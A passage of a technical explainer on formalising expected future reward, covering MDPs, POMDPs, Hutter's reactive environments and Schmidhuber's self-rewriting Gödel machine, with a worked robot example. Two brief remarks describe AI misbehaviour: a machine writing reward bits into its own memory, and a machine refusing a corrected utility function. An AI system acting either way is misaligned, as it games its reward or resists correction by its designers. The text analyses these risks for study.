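# Defining an agent's expected or worst-case future reward in a reactive environment

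## Agents, environments and rewards

An agent's future reward is the sum of the rewards it receives from now until the end of its life. The concept comes from sequential decision theory, which studies series of choices where each choice can change the value of later ones. People in artificial intelligence, control engineering, operations research and economics use future reward to define a decision maker's goal.

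When an agent chooses an action, its total future reward is still undetermined, because it depends on what the agent does next, how its environment responds, and partly on chance. To design a program that maximizes future reward, or to prove a theorem about it, one must first reduce it to a single quantity. This can be the expected future reward, which is an average over the possible futures, or the reward in the worst case. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial, allows either quantity as its goal. Both quantities are defined using the same few components.

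### Cycles, histories and policies

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes how an agent interacts with its environment in a series of cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment then returns an observation *o<sub>k</sub>*, which is whatever the agent perceives, and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history.

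Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines (idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes). The agent's output tape is the environment's input tape, and the environment's output tape is the agent's input tape. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. A machine can read only symbols that have already been written, so the environment's response in cycle *k* may depend on the agent's actions up to and including *a<sub>k</sub>*, but not on later ones. The setup is symmetric except for the reward, a number in the agent's input that the agent has the task of making large.

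Suppose a robot lives at most two hours. Each hour is one cycle, in which the robot goes either NEAR or FAR. NEAR always earns a reward of 1. FAR earns 2 unless the robot breaks down, which happens with probability *b* = 0.1. A breakdown earns 0 for that hour and ends the robot's life. The robot only needs to observe whether it is still running. After either first action, it has another choice only if it survived, so there are four possible plans: FAR-FAR, NEAR-FAR, FAR-NEAR and NEAR-NEAR.

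### Probabilities and expected value

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The distribution μ (mu) describes how an environment responds by giving the probability of each response for any history and action. When the robot goes FAR, μ assigns probability 0.9 to "still running, reward 2" and 0.1 to "broken, reward 0". When it goes NEAR, μ assigns probability 1 to "still running, reward 1".

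Hutter allows these probabilities to describe either an environment that really behaves by chance or our partial information about which deterministic environment it is. They can also describe a mixture of the two, and the calculations are the same in every case.

To get an expected value, multiply each possible number by its probability and add the results. A single FAR trip has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. No robot ever receives 1.8; it is roughly what a large fleet of such robots would average. The same recipe works for whole lifetimes. A policy π together with μ fixes the probability of every complete history *h*, and Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define the expected value of the policy accordingly. With *G*(*h*) for the sum of the rewards in *h*,

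$$\mathrm{EV}(\pi)=\sum_h G(h)\,\Pr(h\mid\pi).$$

The expected future reward of a policy, in a given environment and after a given history, is the policy's *value*.

### States: the MDP and the POMDP

Histories get long, and most of what they contain doesn't affect the future. A **Markov decision process (MDP)** replaces the history with a state that the agent can see. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. The robot needs two states, *running* and *broken*. *Broken* is an absorbing state, which means that it leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0.

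The modeller has some control over whether this Markov condition holds. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it is a property of the model, not of the system, because a model whose predictions depend on the last few states becomes Markovian when those states are combined into one larger state.

A **partially observable MDP (POMDP)** has the same underlying process as an MDP, but the agent gets only observations whose probabilities depend on the state. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot with a sensor for checking a mailbox. When the robot is in the mailroom, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if mail is waiting and 0.05 if the box is empty. Anywhere else, it always reports "no mail". The robot has to act on a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, which it revises after each observation. In *Reinforcement Learning*,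 Murphy (2024) treats the MDP as the special case of a POMDP in which the observation reveals the state.

Hutter avoids both assumptions by treating the complete history as the state. This loses no generality, but each such state then occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

### Solving the robot backwards

It is easiest to work backwards from the last hour. With one hour left, NEAR has an expected reward of 1 and FAR has 1.8, so a robot that is still running should go FAR. With two hours left, going NEAR first and then FAR gives 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Going FAR both times gives 0.9 × (2 + 1.8) = 3.42, since the robot has a one-in-ten chance of breaking in the first hour and a broken robot earns nothing more. The other two plans go NEAR in the last hour and give less. FAR-NEAR gives 0.9 × (2 + 1) = 2.7, and NEAR-NEAR gives 2.

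Choosing FAR in the first hour brings 0.8 more reward on average than choosing NEAR, but it carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the second hour, which is worth 1.8. That risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.18, so FAR-FAR has the highest expected reward.

This calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who published it in 1957. Write *V<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) for the highest expected future reward available from state *s* with *n* cycles left. Then

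$$V_n(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\bigr],\qquad V_0(s)=0.$$

Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for that step. The bracket adds this reward to the highest expected reward obtainable from *s′*. The sum averages that total over the possible next states, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average. For the robot, *V*<sub>1</sub>(*running*) = max(1, 1.8) = 1.8 and *V*<sub>2</sub>(*running*) = max(2.8, 3.42) = 3.42. Replacing the maximum with a fixed plan's own action gives the value of that plan instead of the best one.

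Many textbooks define the reward as a function of the state, or of the state and action. Here the reward has to be inside the sum, because the reward for FAR is 2 or 0 depending on whether the robot is still running afterwards. Hutter's version has the same form, but uses histories instead of states and μ instead of *P*.

An agent that ignores the future term *V<sub>n−1</sub>* can choose badly. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. If it looked only one move ahead, it would play terribly, because almost every move would give a reward of 0. The robot can go wrong in the same way. If *b* were 0.4, a single FAR trip would still be worth more than NEAR, 1.2 compared with 1. Over two hours, though, FAR-FAR would be worth 0.6 × (2 + 1.2) = 1.92 and NEAR-FAR 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, so a robot that maximized only the next reward would take the risky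 trip an hour too early.

The time left can also favour the riskier action. In a simplified version of the office example, the robot starts with mail waiting and a coffee request open, and it must fetch either item before delivering it. Delivering mail always works and gives a reward of 1 per stage from then on. Delivering coffee works three times in ten and gives a reward of 3 per stage. With two actions left, the robot should fetch the mail, since a certain reward of 1 is better than an expected reward of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three left, there is time for two attempts at delivering coffee, and Boutilier and colleagues calculate an expected reward of 2.43 for fetching coffee against 2 for fetching mail. The best action differs even though the state is the same, so over a finite lifetime a policy generally has to depend on the time left.

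### Whose utility function?

Nothing so far requires the robot's program to contain rewards, probabilities or a Bellman equation. A two-line program that sends the robot FAR twice contains none of these and has a value of 3.42.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build their definitions around this point. They describe an agent from the outside, by its *agent function f*, which maps each sequence of percepts to an action (a policy, in other words). An environment *E* consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Both rules are deterministic in the basic version, so running *f* in *E* produces exactly one state history, written effects(*f*, *E*). A utility function *U* assigns a number to each state history. The value of the agent function is then

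$$V(f,E)=U(\mathrm{effects}(f,E)),$$

and if the designer faces a set **E** of possible environments with probabilities *p*(*E*), it is the average

$$V(f,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,V(f,E).$$

The utility function, they write, "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment". It defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents contain a copy of it, as the Gödel machine must because it proves theorems about its own utility. But a mail-sorting machine, for example, can serve its owner's wish for few errors and jams without representing that wish anywhere.

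The robot fits this scheme once its luck is fixed in advance. Imagine that for each hour it is already settled whether a FAR trip in that hour would end in a breakdown. That gives four deterministic environments, and each plan earns a definite total in each of them:

| A FAR trip would end in breakdown | Probability | FAR-FAR | NEAR-FAR | FAR-NEAR | NEAR-NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in neither hour | 0.81 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
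| in the second hour only | 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| in the first hour only | 0.09 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| in both hours | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **3.42** | **2.80** | **2.70** | **2.00** |

The averages match the backward calculation. Hutter states the general result that a probability distribution over deterministic environments leads to the same best actions as a single environment that responds randomly, provided the probabilities correspond.

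Russell and Subramanian call an agent *perfectly rational* if its function maximizes *V*(*f*, **E**) over all possible functions. This is easy to achieve with two hours and two actions, but no real program can do it in tournament chess, because working out the best move takes longer than the clock allows. They propose maximizing over only the programs that a given machine can run. Both definitions maximize the same quantity, so one can define future reward before asking how well any agent can pursue it.

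### What the example assumed

The figure of 3.42 depends on several unstated choices. One is which rewards to count. The sum covered two hours because the robot ran for only that long, but for a robot with no fixed end, we would have to decide how far ahead to look. The designer also supplied the rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat this case, where the reward may depend on things the agent never sees, separately from the case where the agent's own observations determine the reward.

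Adding up rewards for single states also limits which goals can be expressed. Boutilier and colleagues mention a rule that mail must not sit undelivered for more than ten minutes, which no such sum can express unless the state also records how long the mail has been waiting. Bowling and colleagues give the exact condition under which rewards can be added: putting the same step before two possible futures may change the strength of the preference between them only by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the step. A factor of 1 at every step gives the plain sum used for the robot. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that even rational preferences over a Markovian process may need a second signal, which multiplies later rewards.

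The breakdown probability was given as 0.1, but Murphy notes that the environment's distribution is usually unknown. The best plan can depend on that distribution, as the case of *b* = 0.4 shows.

The standard defence of using the average is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences never form a cycle. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the person prefers, a condition called *independence*. Finally, for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one ranked between them. These conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as that person does.

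Each condition rules out some preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the first condition excludes goals that cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues show that the goal of maximizing one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate independence. An owner who ranks plans only by their worst outcome also violates independence.

The robot calculation averaged the sum of the rewards, but the theorem only justifies averaging *some* utility of whole histories, which need not be that sum. Suppose the owner needs 2 units and has no use for more. Then a total of 4 is worth only 2 to her, so FAR-FAR drops to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, NEAR-FAR comes to 1.9, and NEAR-NEAR is the best plan with 2. Her preference for NEAR-NEAR satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

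## How the Gödel machine writes future reward as an axiom

The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved, from axioms stored in that code, that the rewrite raises its utility. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber lets the designer supply the utility function as an axiom, and his standard example is expected future reward. The owner who has no use for more than 2 units could supply her own utility function instead.

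To prove anything about future reward, the machine needs every premise in formal symbols. These include how a reward reaches the machine and when its life ends, which could be stated in ordinary English in the two-hour robot example.

### The machine and its environment

Time runs in steps *t* = 1, 2, … up to *T*, the last step of the machine's life. The designer might not know *T* in advance. Schmidhuber also calls these steps cycles, but they are far shorter than the robot's hourly cycles. The hardware performs one elementary operation per step, so an hour on a modern processor contains trillions of steps.

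At step *t* the machine has a state *s*(*t*), a string of bits that holds everything inside the machine. One part of the string, *time*, holds the number of the current step. Another, *x*, holds the latest input from the environment, and *y* holds the output, which could be a control signal for a robot's motors. The program *p* is also part of *s*. Its initial version, *p*(1), divides its time between a proof searcher and a problem solver, which turns inputs into outputs and can be any known learning algorithm.

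*Env*(*t*) is the state of the environment. The set of possible environment states may be uncountable, and the designer may know little about it. A transition function *F*, which the hardware fixes, gives the machine's next state:

$$s(t)=F\bigl(s(t-1),\,Env(t-1)\bigr).$$

The environment has no matching function. *Env*(*t*) may depend on chance and on *s*(*t*−1), and therefore on the machine's past outputs.

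The short steps let the specification include the time spent thinking. Every instruction the proof searcher runs uses up part of the machine's limited lifetime, so a long search can reduce the reward the machine collects, and any proof about its future reward has to account for this.

### The utility formula

The 2006 revision of *Gödel Machines* defines utility as

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right].$$

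*r*(τ) is the reward at step τ, a real number that arrives with the input and so becomes part of *s*(τ). The sum starts at the present step, which the machine reads from *time*, and ends at *T*, the last step of its life. *E*<sub>μ</sub> is the expected value under the environment's distribution μ, and the vertical bar means that this value is conditional on the present states of the machine and the environment. The result is one real number for each pair of states. *T* is inside the brackets, so it can vary with chance and with the machine's actions. An action that prolongs the machine's life adds terms to the sum.

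The state *s* already includes the program that chooses the actions, so the formula has no separate term for a policy. If *p* contains the plan FAR-FAR, *u* is 3.42 at the start and 1.8 once the robot has survived the first hour. If *p* contains NEAR-FAR, *u* starts at 2.8. A machine that modifies itself can therefore compare two programs by comparing *u* for the two states that contain them.

The utility *u* is conditioned on both *s* and *Env*, but the machine can read *s* and not *Env*, so it matters how the designer models breakdowns. If they happen by chance during the trip, the chance belongs to μ and the figures above hold. But if *Env* already determines which trips would end in a breakdown, as in the four deterministic environments of the earlier table, then the formula, taken literally, doesn't average over those environments. For FAR-FAR, *u* is 4, 2, 0 or 0, depending on the actual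 environment, and NEAR-FAR does better in two of the four. The machine cannot tell which environment it is in, so it could never prove that FAR-FAR has the higher utility. A designer who wants the average has to put the uncertainty into μ, or average *u* over a belief state as in a POMDP.

### What changed after 2003

The first version of the formula ended the sum at a different point. In 2003 Schmidhuber wrote

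$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{E_\mu(T\mid s,Env)} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right],$$

so the sum ran to the *expected* lifetime. The version with the actual lifetime was in place by 2005, when Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, presented the machine at a conference on neural networks.

Suppose a life lasts either 1 step or 9 steps, with equal chance, and each step alive earns a reward of 1. The later formula gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5. The 2003 formula sums only up to the expected lifetime, which is 5 steps. The first step certainly earns 1, and steps two to five each earn 1 with probability ½, so the total is 1 + 4 × ½ = 3. The sum leaves out steps six to nine, although the machine has an even chance of living through them.

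The choice of formula can reverse a decision. A life that certainly lasts 4 steps is worth 4 under both formulas. An agent using the 2003 formula therefore prefers the certain life to the gamble, 4 against 3, while an agent using the later formula prefers the gamble, 5 against 4.

The two-hour robot runs into the same trouble. With FAR-FAR it has a one-in-ten chance of living only one hour, so its expected lifetime is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 hours. A sum that runs to 1.9 contains only the first hour, and FAR-FAR falls from 3.42 to 1.8. With NEAR-FAR the robot always lasts into the second hour, so that plan keeps its full 2.8 and becomes the best of the four. (One could round 1.9 up to 2 and get the old answer back, but the example with 1 or 9 steps involves no rounding.)

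The second change is to μ, which in 2003 was "some axiomatized prior distribution", a single distribution that the environment axioms specified. From 2005 on, μ is a possibly unknown member of a set *M*, which reflects whatever the designer knows about the environment. This version requires less of the designer, but when *M* has several members, *u* can have a different value for each, and the formula contains no rule for combining these values.

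### The six groups of axioms

The formula is one axiom among many. Schmidhuber sorts the initial axioms into six groups, and the two-hour robot would need something from each:

| Axioms | What they describe | For the two-hour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each instruction changes *s* from one step to the next | the workings of its processor |
| Reward | which inputs count as reward, what computations and outputs cost, and how these add up over a life | NEAR earns 1; FAR earns 2, or 0 after a breakdown |
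| Environment | how inputs may respond to outputs | a FAR trip ends in a breakdown with probability 0.1 |
| Uncertainty | arithmetic, calculus, probability theory, statistics and the handling of strings | the rules that turn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 into 1.8 |
| Initial state | the contents of *s* at step 1, in full or in part | the plan that *p*(1) contains |
| Utility | the function *u* | the expected total for both hours |

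*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), a journal version of the design, gives a sample axiom for rewards. It covers any period from step *t*<sub>1</sub> to a later step *t*<sub>2</sub> of the machine's life. If bits 17 and 18 of *s* are 11 at step *t*<sub>2</sub>, the total reward for the period is 3 higher than the total up to the previous step. Other axioms have to cover the remaining values of the two bits. For the two-hour robot, 10 could add 2, 01 could add 1 and 00 could add nothing.

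Schmidhuber's example requires that only external inputs can change these two bits. Otherwise, the machine could raise its total by writing 11 into its own memory, and it might well find a proof that rewriting itself to do so increases its utility.

The designer can choose weak or strong axioms about the environment. A weak axiom states only that the environment follows some unknown distribution that a program could compute from the history so far. A stronger one states that the environment is an unknown deterministic program drawn from the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The designer could also assume that the current input always identifies the environment's state, as in an MDP, or even that the environment is completely predictable. Stronger axioms make more theorems provable but are more likely to be false.

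Together with the uncertainty axioms, they let the machine prove statements about its future inputs. Schmidhuber's sample theorem concerns moments when five particular bits of *s* read 01011, five particular input bits read 00000, and the machine has more than 15,597 steps left. For every such moment, and for every μ in *M*, there is a step within the next 15,597 at which six other input bits will read 011011 with a probability above 998/1000. The order of the quantifiers matters here. The theorem doesn't merely promise that the pattern will probably turn up at some point. For each μ there is a specific step at which it is almost sure to be there. (The 2003 version of this theorem has no "for every μ in *M*", since μ was then a single distribution.)

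The initial-state axioms describe a program that contains them. Schmidhuber points out that this self-reference is possible, because a program can print its own text and so can include a full description of itself. The description can also be incomplete, since the machine can prove many things about its behaviour without a full one.

The machine also gets premises by observation while it runs. A special instruction reads part of *s* and adds its contents to the current proof as a theorem with a time label, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine doesn't have to derive this from its initial state, because it has already established it by running. Inputs enter proofs in the same way.

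### The gasoline robot as a specification

Schmidhuber also describes a robot that needs at least 1 litre of gasoline per hour and has to find hidden depots, each with a limited supply. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime. It dies if its tank runs empty or it falls off a cliff, among other causes, and after 100 years at the latest.

In this specification, the robot receives a constant reward *c* for every step it is alive. Its life ends when its tank is empty, it has a fatal accident or it reaches the 100-year limit, whichever comes first. The robot doesn't know the environment's responses at the start, but they are assumed to come from the Speed Prior. Because the Speed Prior is a single distribution, *u* has only one value for each pair of states. Schmidhuber adds that this prior allows a computable strategy for making near-optimal predictions.

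The robot needs roughly 877,000 litres of gasoline to run for a full century, so it has to search for depots to keep collecting reward. The specification doesn't reward gasoline itself, but the rule about when life ends makes a full tank valuable. The "and so on" is harmless in an example, but a real designer would have to replace it with a complete list of the ways the robot can die, because the machine can only reason about those its axioms cover.

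In the later formula, utility is *c* times the robot's expected number of remaining steps. Schmidhuber remarks that a robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore also maximize its expected lifetime. He makes the same remark in 2003, but it doesn't follow from the 2003 formula. That formula counts only steps before the expected end of life, as with the lives of 1 or 9 steps, so it can assign a higher utility to a safe short life than to a risky one that is longer on average.

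Problems that involve little or no interaction fit the same framework. If the machine should find a short round trip through a network, the designer can give it a single reward at step *T*, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far, or 0 if there is none. If it should prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as quickly as possible, the reward is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time it needs to produce and verify the first such proof.

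### The target theorem

The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line and can add only axioms, consequences of earlier lines and observations of *s*, so it cannot include an invalid step. A proof technique can also place a candidate rewrite in a variable called *switchprog*. The machine executes *switchprog* only when a bit called *switchbit*, which starts at 0, is set to 1. *switchprog* may then change almost anything in *s*, including the proof searcher.

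The machine sets the bit only after it has proved a target theorem of the form

$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]\;>\;u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr].$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for a replacement. The left side is the utility of the state that results when *switchbit* is set to 1 and everything else in *s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) stays as it is. The right side is the utility when *switchbit* is set to 0 instead. The step *t*<sub>1</sub> lies slightly in the future because checking a proof and setting the bit both take time. If too little time remains before *t*<sub>1</sub>, the machine doesn't switch.

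In 2003 Schmidhuber wrote this comparison with ordinary "if … then" statements: if the bit is 1, the utility is *Q*<sup>1</sup>, and if the bit is 0, the utility is *Q*<sup>2</sup>. Together, these statements were meant to imply that *Q*<sup>1</sup> is greater than *Q*<sup>2</sup>. In standard logic, however, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The bit has only one value at step *t*<sub>1</sub>, so one of the two statements is true whatever utility it specifies, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The later notation avoids this problem by applying *u* to two different states. At most one of them will occur, but *u* can have a value for both, provided that *F* and μ determine how events would continue from either.

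The machine only needs to prove which of the two utilities is larger, not calculate them. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of some part of the proof searcher. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that doing so has the higher utility, whatever the exact value of *u*.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

A rule that accepts any improvement could get stuck, because a small gain now might block a larger one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule this out. It applies to any formalizable utility function *u* and assumes a consistent axiom system, one that never proves both a statement and its negation. If the machine executes a *switchprog* because it has proved the target theorem, then the utility of starting that *switchprog* is higher than the utility of waiting for the proof searcher to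 produce another *switchprog*.

In the proof, the machine can either execute the present *switchprog* at *t*<sub>1</sub> or keep searching. Continuing the search includes everything the searcher would find later and every rewrite the machine would make as a result, so the right side of the target theorem includes the value of all these alternatives. Schmidhuber argues that if waiting were better, a consistent system could not prove that switching is better.

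Suppose the two-hour robot's program contains NEAR-NEAR, worth 2, and its proof searcher, if left running, would find and install FAR-FAR before the first trip. Suppose also that the searcher first finds a *switchprog* that installs NEAR-FAR, worth 2.8, and deletes the proof searcher. The right side of the target theorem is then 3.42, so the theorem is false and the robot should wait, even though NEAR-FAR is worth more than NEAR-NEAR.

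In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, and it will go hungry if it keeps searching for one. A crude rewrite that sends it out at once has higher utility than a perfect one that comes too late. "Globally optimal" therefore means best among the alternatives that this particular searcher could find in time, and a better program may exist that it would never have reached.

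However, the short proof has a gap. It moves from "the machine has proved that switching is better" to "switching is better". That step requires *soundness*, which means that everything the system proves is true. Consistency isn't enough, because a consistent system can prove false statements.

Gödel's work provides the standard example of a consistent system that proves something false. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. Consistency would rule out proofs of false comparisons between two utilities if the system could also prove every true comparison, because a proof of a false one would then contradict a proof of a true one. But Schmidhuber stresses that some true comparisons have no proof.

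In practice, errors are more likely to come from the environment axioms than from arithmetic. Suppose the robot's axioms put the breakdown probability at 0.1, but it is really 0.4. If the program contains NEAR-FAR, the machine can prove that changing to FAR-FAR raises its utility from 2.8 to 3.42. When it makes the change, its true expected reward falls from 2.2 to 1.92. The axioms are still consistent, because they correctly describe a robot that breaks down less often.

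The guarantee is also relative to *u*. Schmidhuber considers whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that assigns huge rewards. He replies that it cannot, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function. But this requirement also protects a bad utility function. If a machine controlled the two-hour robot with the 2003 formula and someone offered it the later, corrected formula, it would refuse. Adopting the later formula would lead to FAR-FAR, which is worth 1.8 under the old formula, while keeping the old formula would lead to NEAR-FAR, which is worth 2.8 under it.

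### Limits and replies

The machine's main limitation, as Schmidhuber states, is that it must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and environments and utility functions can be constructed for which the machine will never prove any target theorem. Because its time and memory are limited, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs exist but are too long to find.

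Rice's theorem doesn't rule out useful proofs, although it looks like an even stronger objection. It says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property, which suggests that only trivial improvements would be provable. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions on infinite domains, whereas his machine deals with the limited number of events in one lifetime. He also points out that many theorems about machine learning are limited to properties that are trivial in Rice's sense but widely regarded as non-trivial. Neither reply establishes how often a machine would find a useful proof.

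Some useful proofs would be short. Schmidhuber imagines starting the machine with Hutter's agent AIXI(*t*,*l*), which examines all proofs up to a certain length before it takes its first action. If the environment gives the highest reward for pressing a lever repeatedly, a few axioms are enough to prove that the machine should stop examining proofs and start pressing the lever. Schmidhuber designed this case to be easy, and he says that in general one doesn't know in advance whether a given program allows a provable improvement.

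Schmidhuber also answers two objections about the real world. The first is that the environment may not be computable. Theorems about such an environment are still finite strings of symbols, as they are in physics textbooks that deal with all the real numbers, and they may be enough to find a strategy that provably maximizes utility. The second is that physical hardware makes errors. The designer can extend the probabilities to cover the machine itself, but then theorems are true only with some probability.

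Schmidhuber answers the complaint that a machine which insists on proof will miss too much by saying that without a proof of a rewrite's utility, "humans cannot do much either". This is his weakest reply, because people constantly adopt changes that worked when they tried them, without being able to prove that they are improvements. His own earlier programs did something similar. Their *success-story algorithm* let a program modify itself and later undid the modifications that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. Schmidhuber considers this less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, since it measures only past usefulness. He also objects that fully testing one way of behaving would take a general agent its whole life.

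The 2009 version keeps the formal utility function and the requirement of proof, but relaxes the target theorem from > to ≥, so the machine may make any change that provably does not lower utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which language models edit a programming agent's code, goes back to testing. It scores each edited version on programming benchmarks instead of proving a theorem about future reward.

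## Environments that react to the agent's actions

The Gödel machine's utility is an expected value under the environment's distribution μ. Because the machine's actions can change what it will observe, μ cannot be an ordinary distribution over sequences of observations, as it could be if the machine only watched its surroundings.

A *reactive environment* is one whose next observation and reward may depend on the agent's earlier actions. In a *passive environment*, the observations don't depend on the agent's actions. Tomorrow's weather is passive because a forecast doesn't affect it, although the forecaster's reward depends on whether her forecast was right. A chess opponent is reactive because his reply depends on the agent's move.

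This difference affects how far ahead an agent has to look. A forecaster who earns a reward of 1 for each correct forecast can maximize her total by maximizing each day's reward separately, because today's forecast changes neither tomorrow's weather nor what she will know about it. Hutter notes that sequence prediction usually works in this greedy way. In a reactive environment, the greedy approach can fail, as it did for the chess program that looked only one move ahead.

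### One distribution for each sequence of actions

The probability that the robot is still running after the first hour is 0.9 if it goes FAR and 1 if it goes NEAR. We could get a single probability by assuming how often the robot goes FAR, but it would depend on the robot's policy as well as the environment. To compare policies, we need a separate distribution for each sequence of actions.

Write *e<sub>k</sub>* for the response in cycle *k*, meaning the observation and the reward together. Then μ has to supply the probability μ(*e*<sub>1</sub>…*e<sub>n</sub>* | *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>n</sub>*) of every sequence of responses, given every sequence of actions. For the robot, this is a short table:

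| Actions | Possible responses and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| NEAR, NEAR | rewards 1 and 1: probability 1 |
| NEAR, FAR | rewards 1 and 2: 0.9; reward 1, then breakdown: 0.1 |
| FAR, NEAR | rewards 2 and 1: 0.9; breakdown in the first hour: 0.1 |
| FAR, FAR | rewards 2 and 2: 0.81; reward 2, then breakdown: 0.09; breakdown in the first hour: 0.1 |

Each row adds up to 1, but the probability of a first-hour breakdown also must not depend on what the robot does in the second hour. If the last row gave a first-hour breakdown a probability of 0.3 while the FAR-NEAR row kept 0.1, every row could still add up to 1. But nobody could simulate that environment one hour at a time, because the robot makes its second choice only after the first response has arrived.

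Hutter therefore requires μ to be *chronological*, which means that no response may depend on later actions. In symbols,

$$\sum_{e_k}\mu(e_1\ldots e_k\mid a_1\ldots a_k)=\mu(e_1\ldots e_{k-1}\mid a_1\ldots a_{k-1}).$$

Summing over the last response gives the probability of the earlier responses, which doesn't depend on the last action *a<sub>k</sub>*. In the robot's table, the probability of surviving a first FAR trip is 0.9 whether the next action is FAR (0.81 + 0.09) or NEAR.

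The condition makes it possible to split each entry of the table into steps:

$$\mu(e_1\ldots e_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\mu(e_k\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}\,a_k).$$

Each factor is the probability of one response, given the history so far and the latest action. The environment's description doesn't specify how likely the agent is to take any action.

### Hutter's two forms of a known environment

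AIμ is Hutter's name for the agent that maximizes its expected total reward in an environment whose probability distribution μ is known. He describes this environment in two ways.

In the functional form, the environment is a deterministic function *q* that turns any sequence of actions into a sequence of responses, and μ assigns a probability to each such function. The robot's four deterministic environments were examples of such functions. *V<sub>km</sub>*(π, *q*) is the total reward that policy π earns with the function *q* in cycles *k* to *m*. As in the robot's table, the value of the policy is the average of these totals.

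Once the agent has a history *h*, some functions drop out because they would have responded differently. Hutter averages over the set *Q<sub>h</sub>* of functions that remain:

$$V_{km}^{\pi}(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\in Q_h}\mu(q)\,V_{km}(\pi,q)}{\sum_{q\in Q_h}\mu(q)}.$$

If the robot has survived a FAR trip in the first hour, two of its four environments remain, with probabilities 0.81 and 0.09. Another FAR trip earns 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so its value is (0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.9 = 1.8, the same as in the backward calculation.

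The explicit form uses the step-by-step probabilities μ(*e<sub>k</sub>* | history, *a<sub>k</sub>*) instead. To get from functions to steps, add up the probabilities of all the functions that would give the responses in question:

$$\mu(e_1\ldots e_k\mid a_1\ldots a_k)=\sum_{q:\;q(a_1\ldots a_k)=e_1\ldots e_k}\mu(q).$$

With this equation, the agent takes the same actions under both forms. This is Hutter's equivalence theorem, which the robot's matching averages illustrated. For any given policy, the functions can be grouped by the history they produce with it. The policy earns the same reward with every function in a group, and the functions' combined probability is the step-by-step probability of that history. Both forms therefore give every policy the same value.

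The functional form still contains more information than the step-by-step probabilities. Suppose an agent may flip one of two coins, each of which lands heads half the time. The coins could be independent, or a hidden mechanism could make them always land alike. These are different distributions over response functions, but they have the same step-by-step probabilities, and an agent that flips only one coin could never tell them apart. The value doesn't depend on what the other coin would have shown. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) goes further and builds a theory of learning that defines no rewards for the options an agent didn't take, whereas the usual theory of repeated choice uses those rewards to judge the agent.

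### The value as a sum over histories

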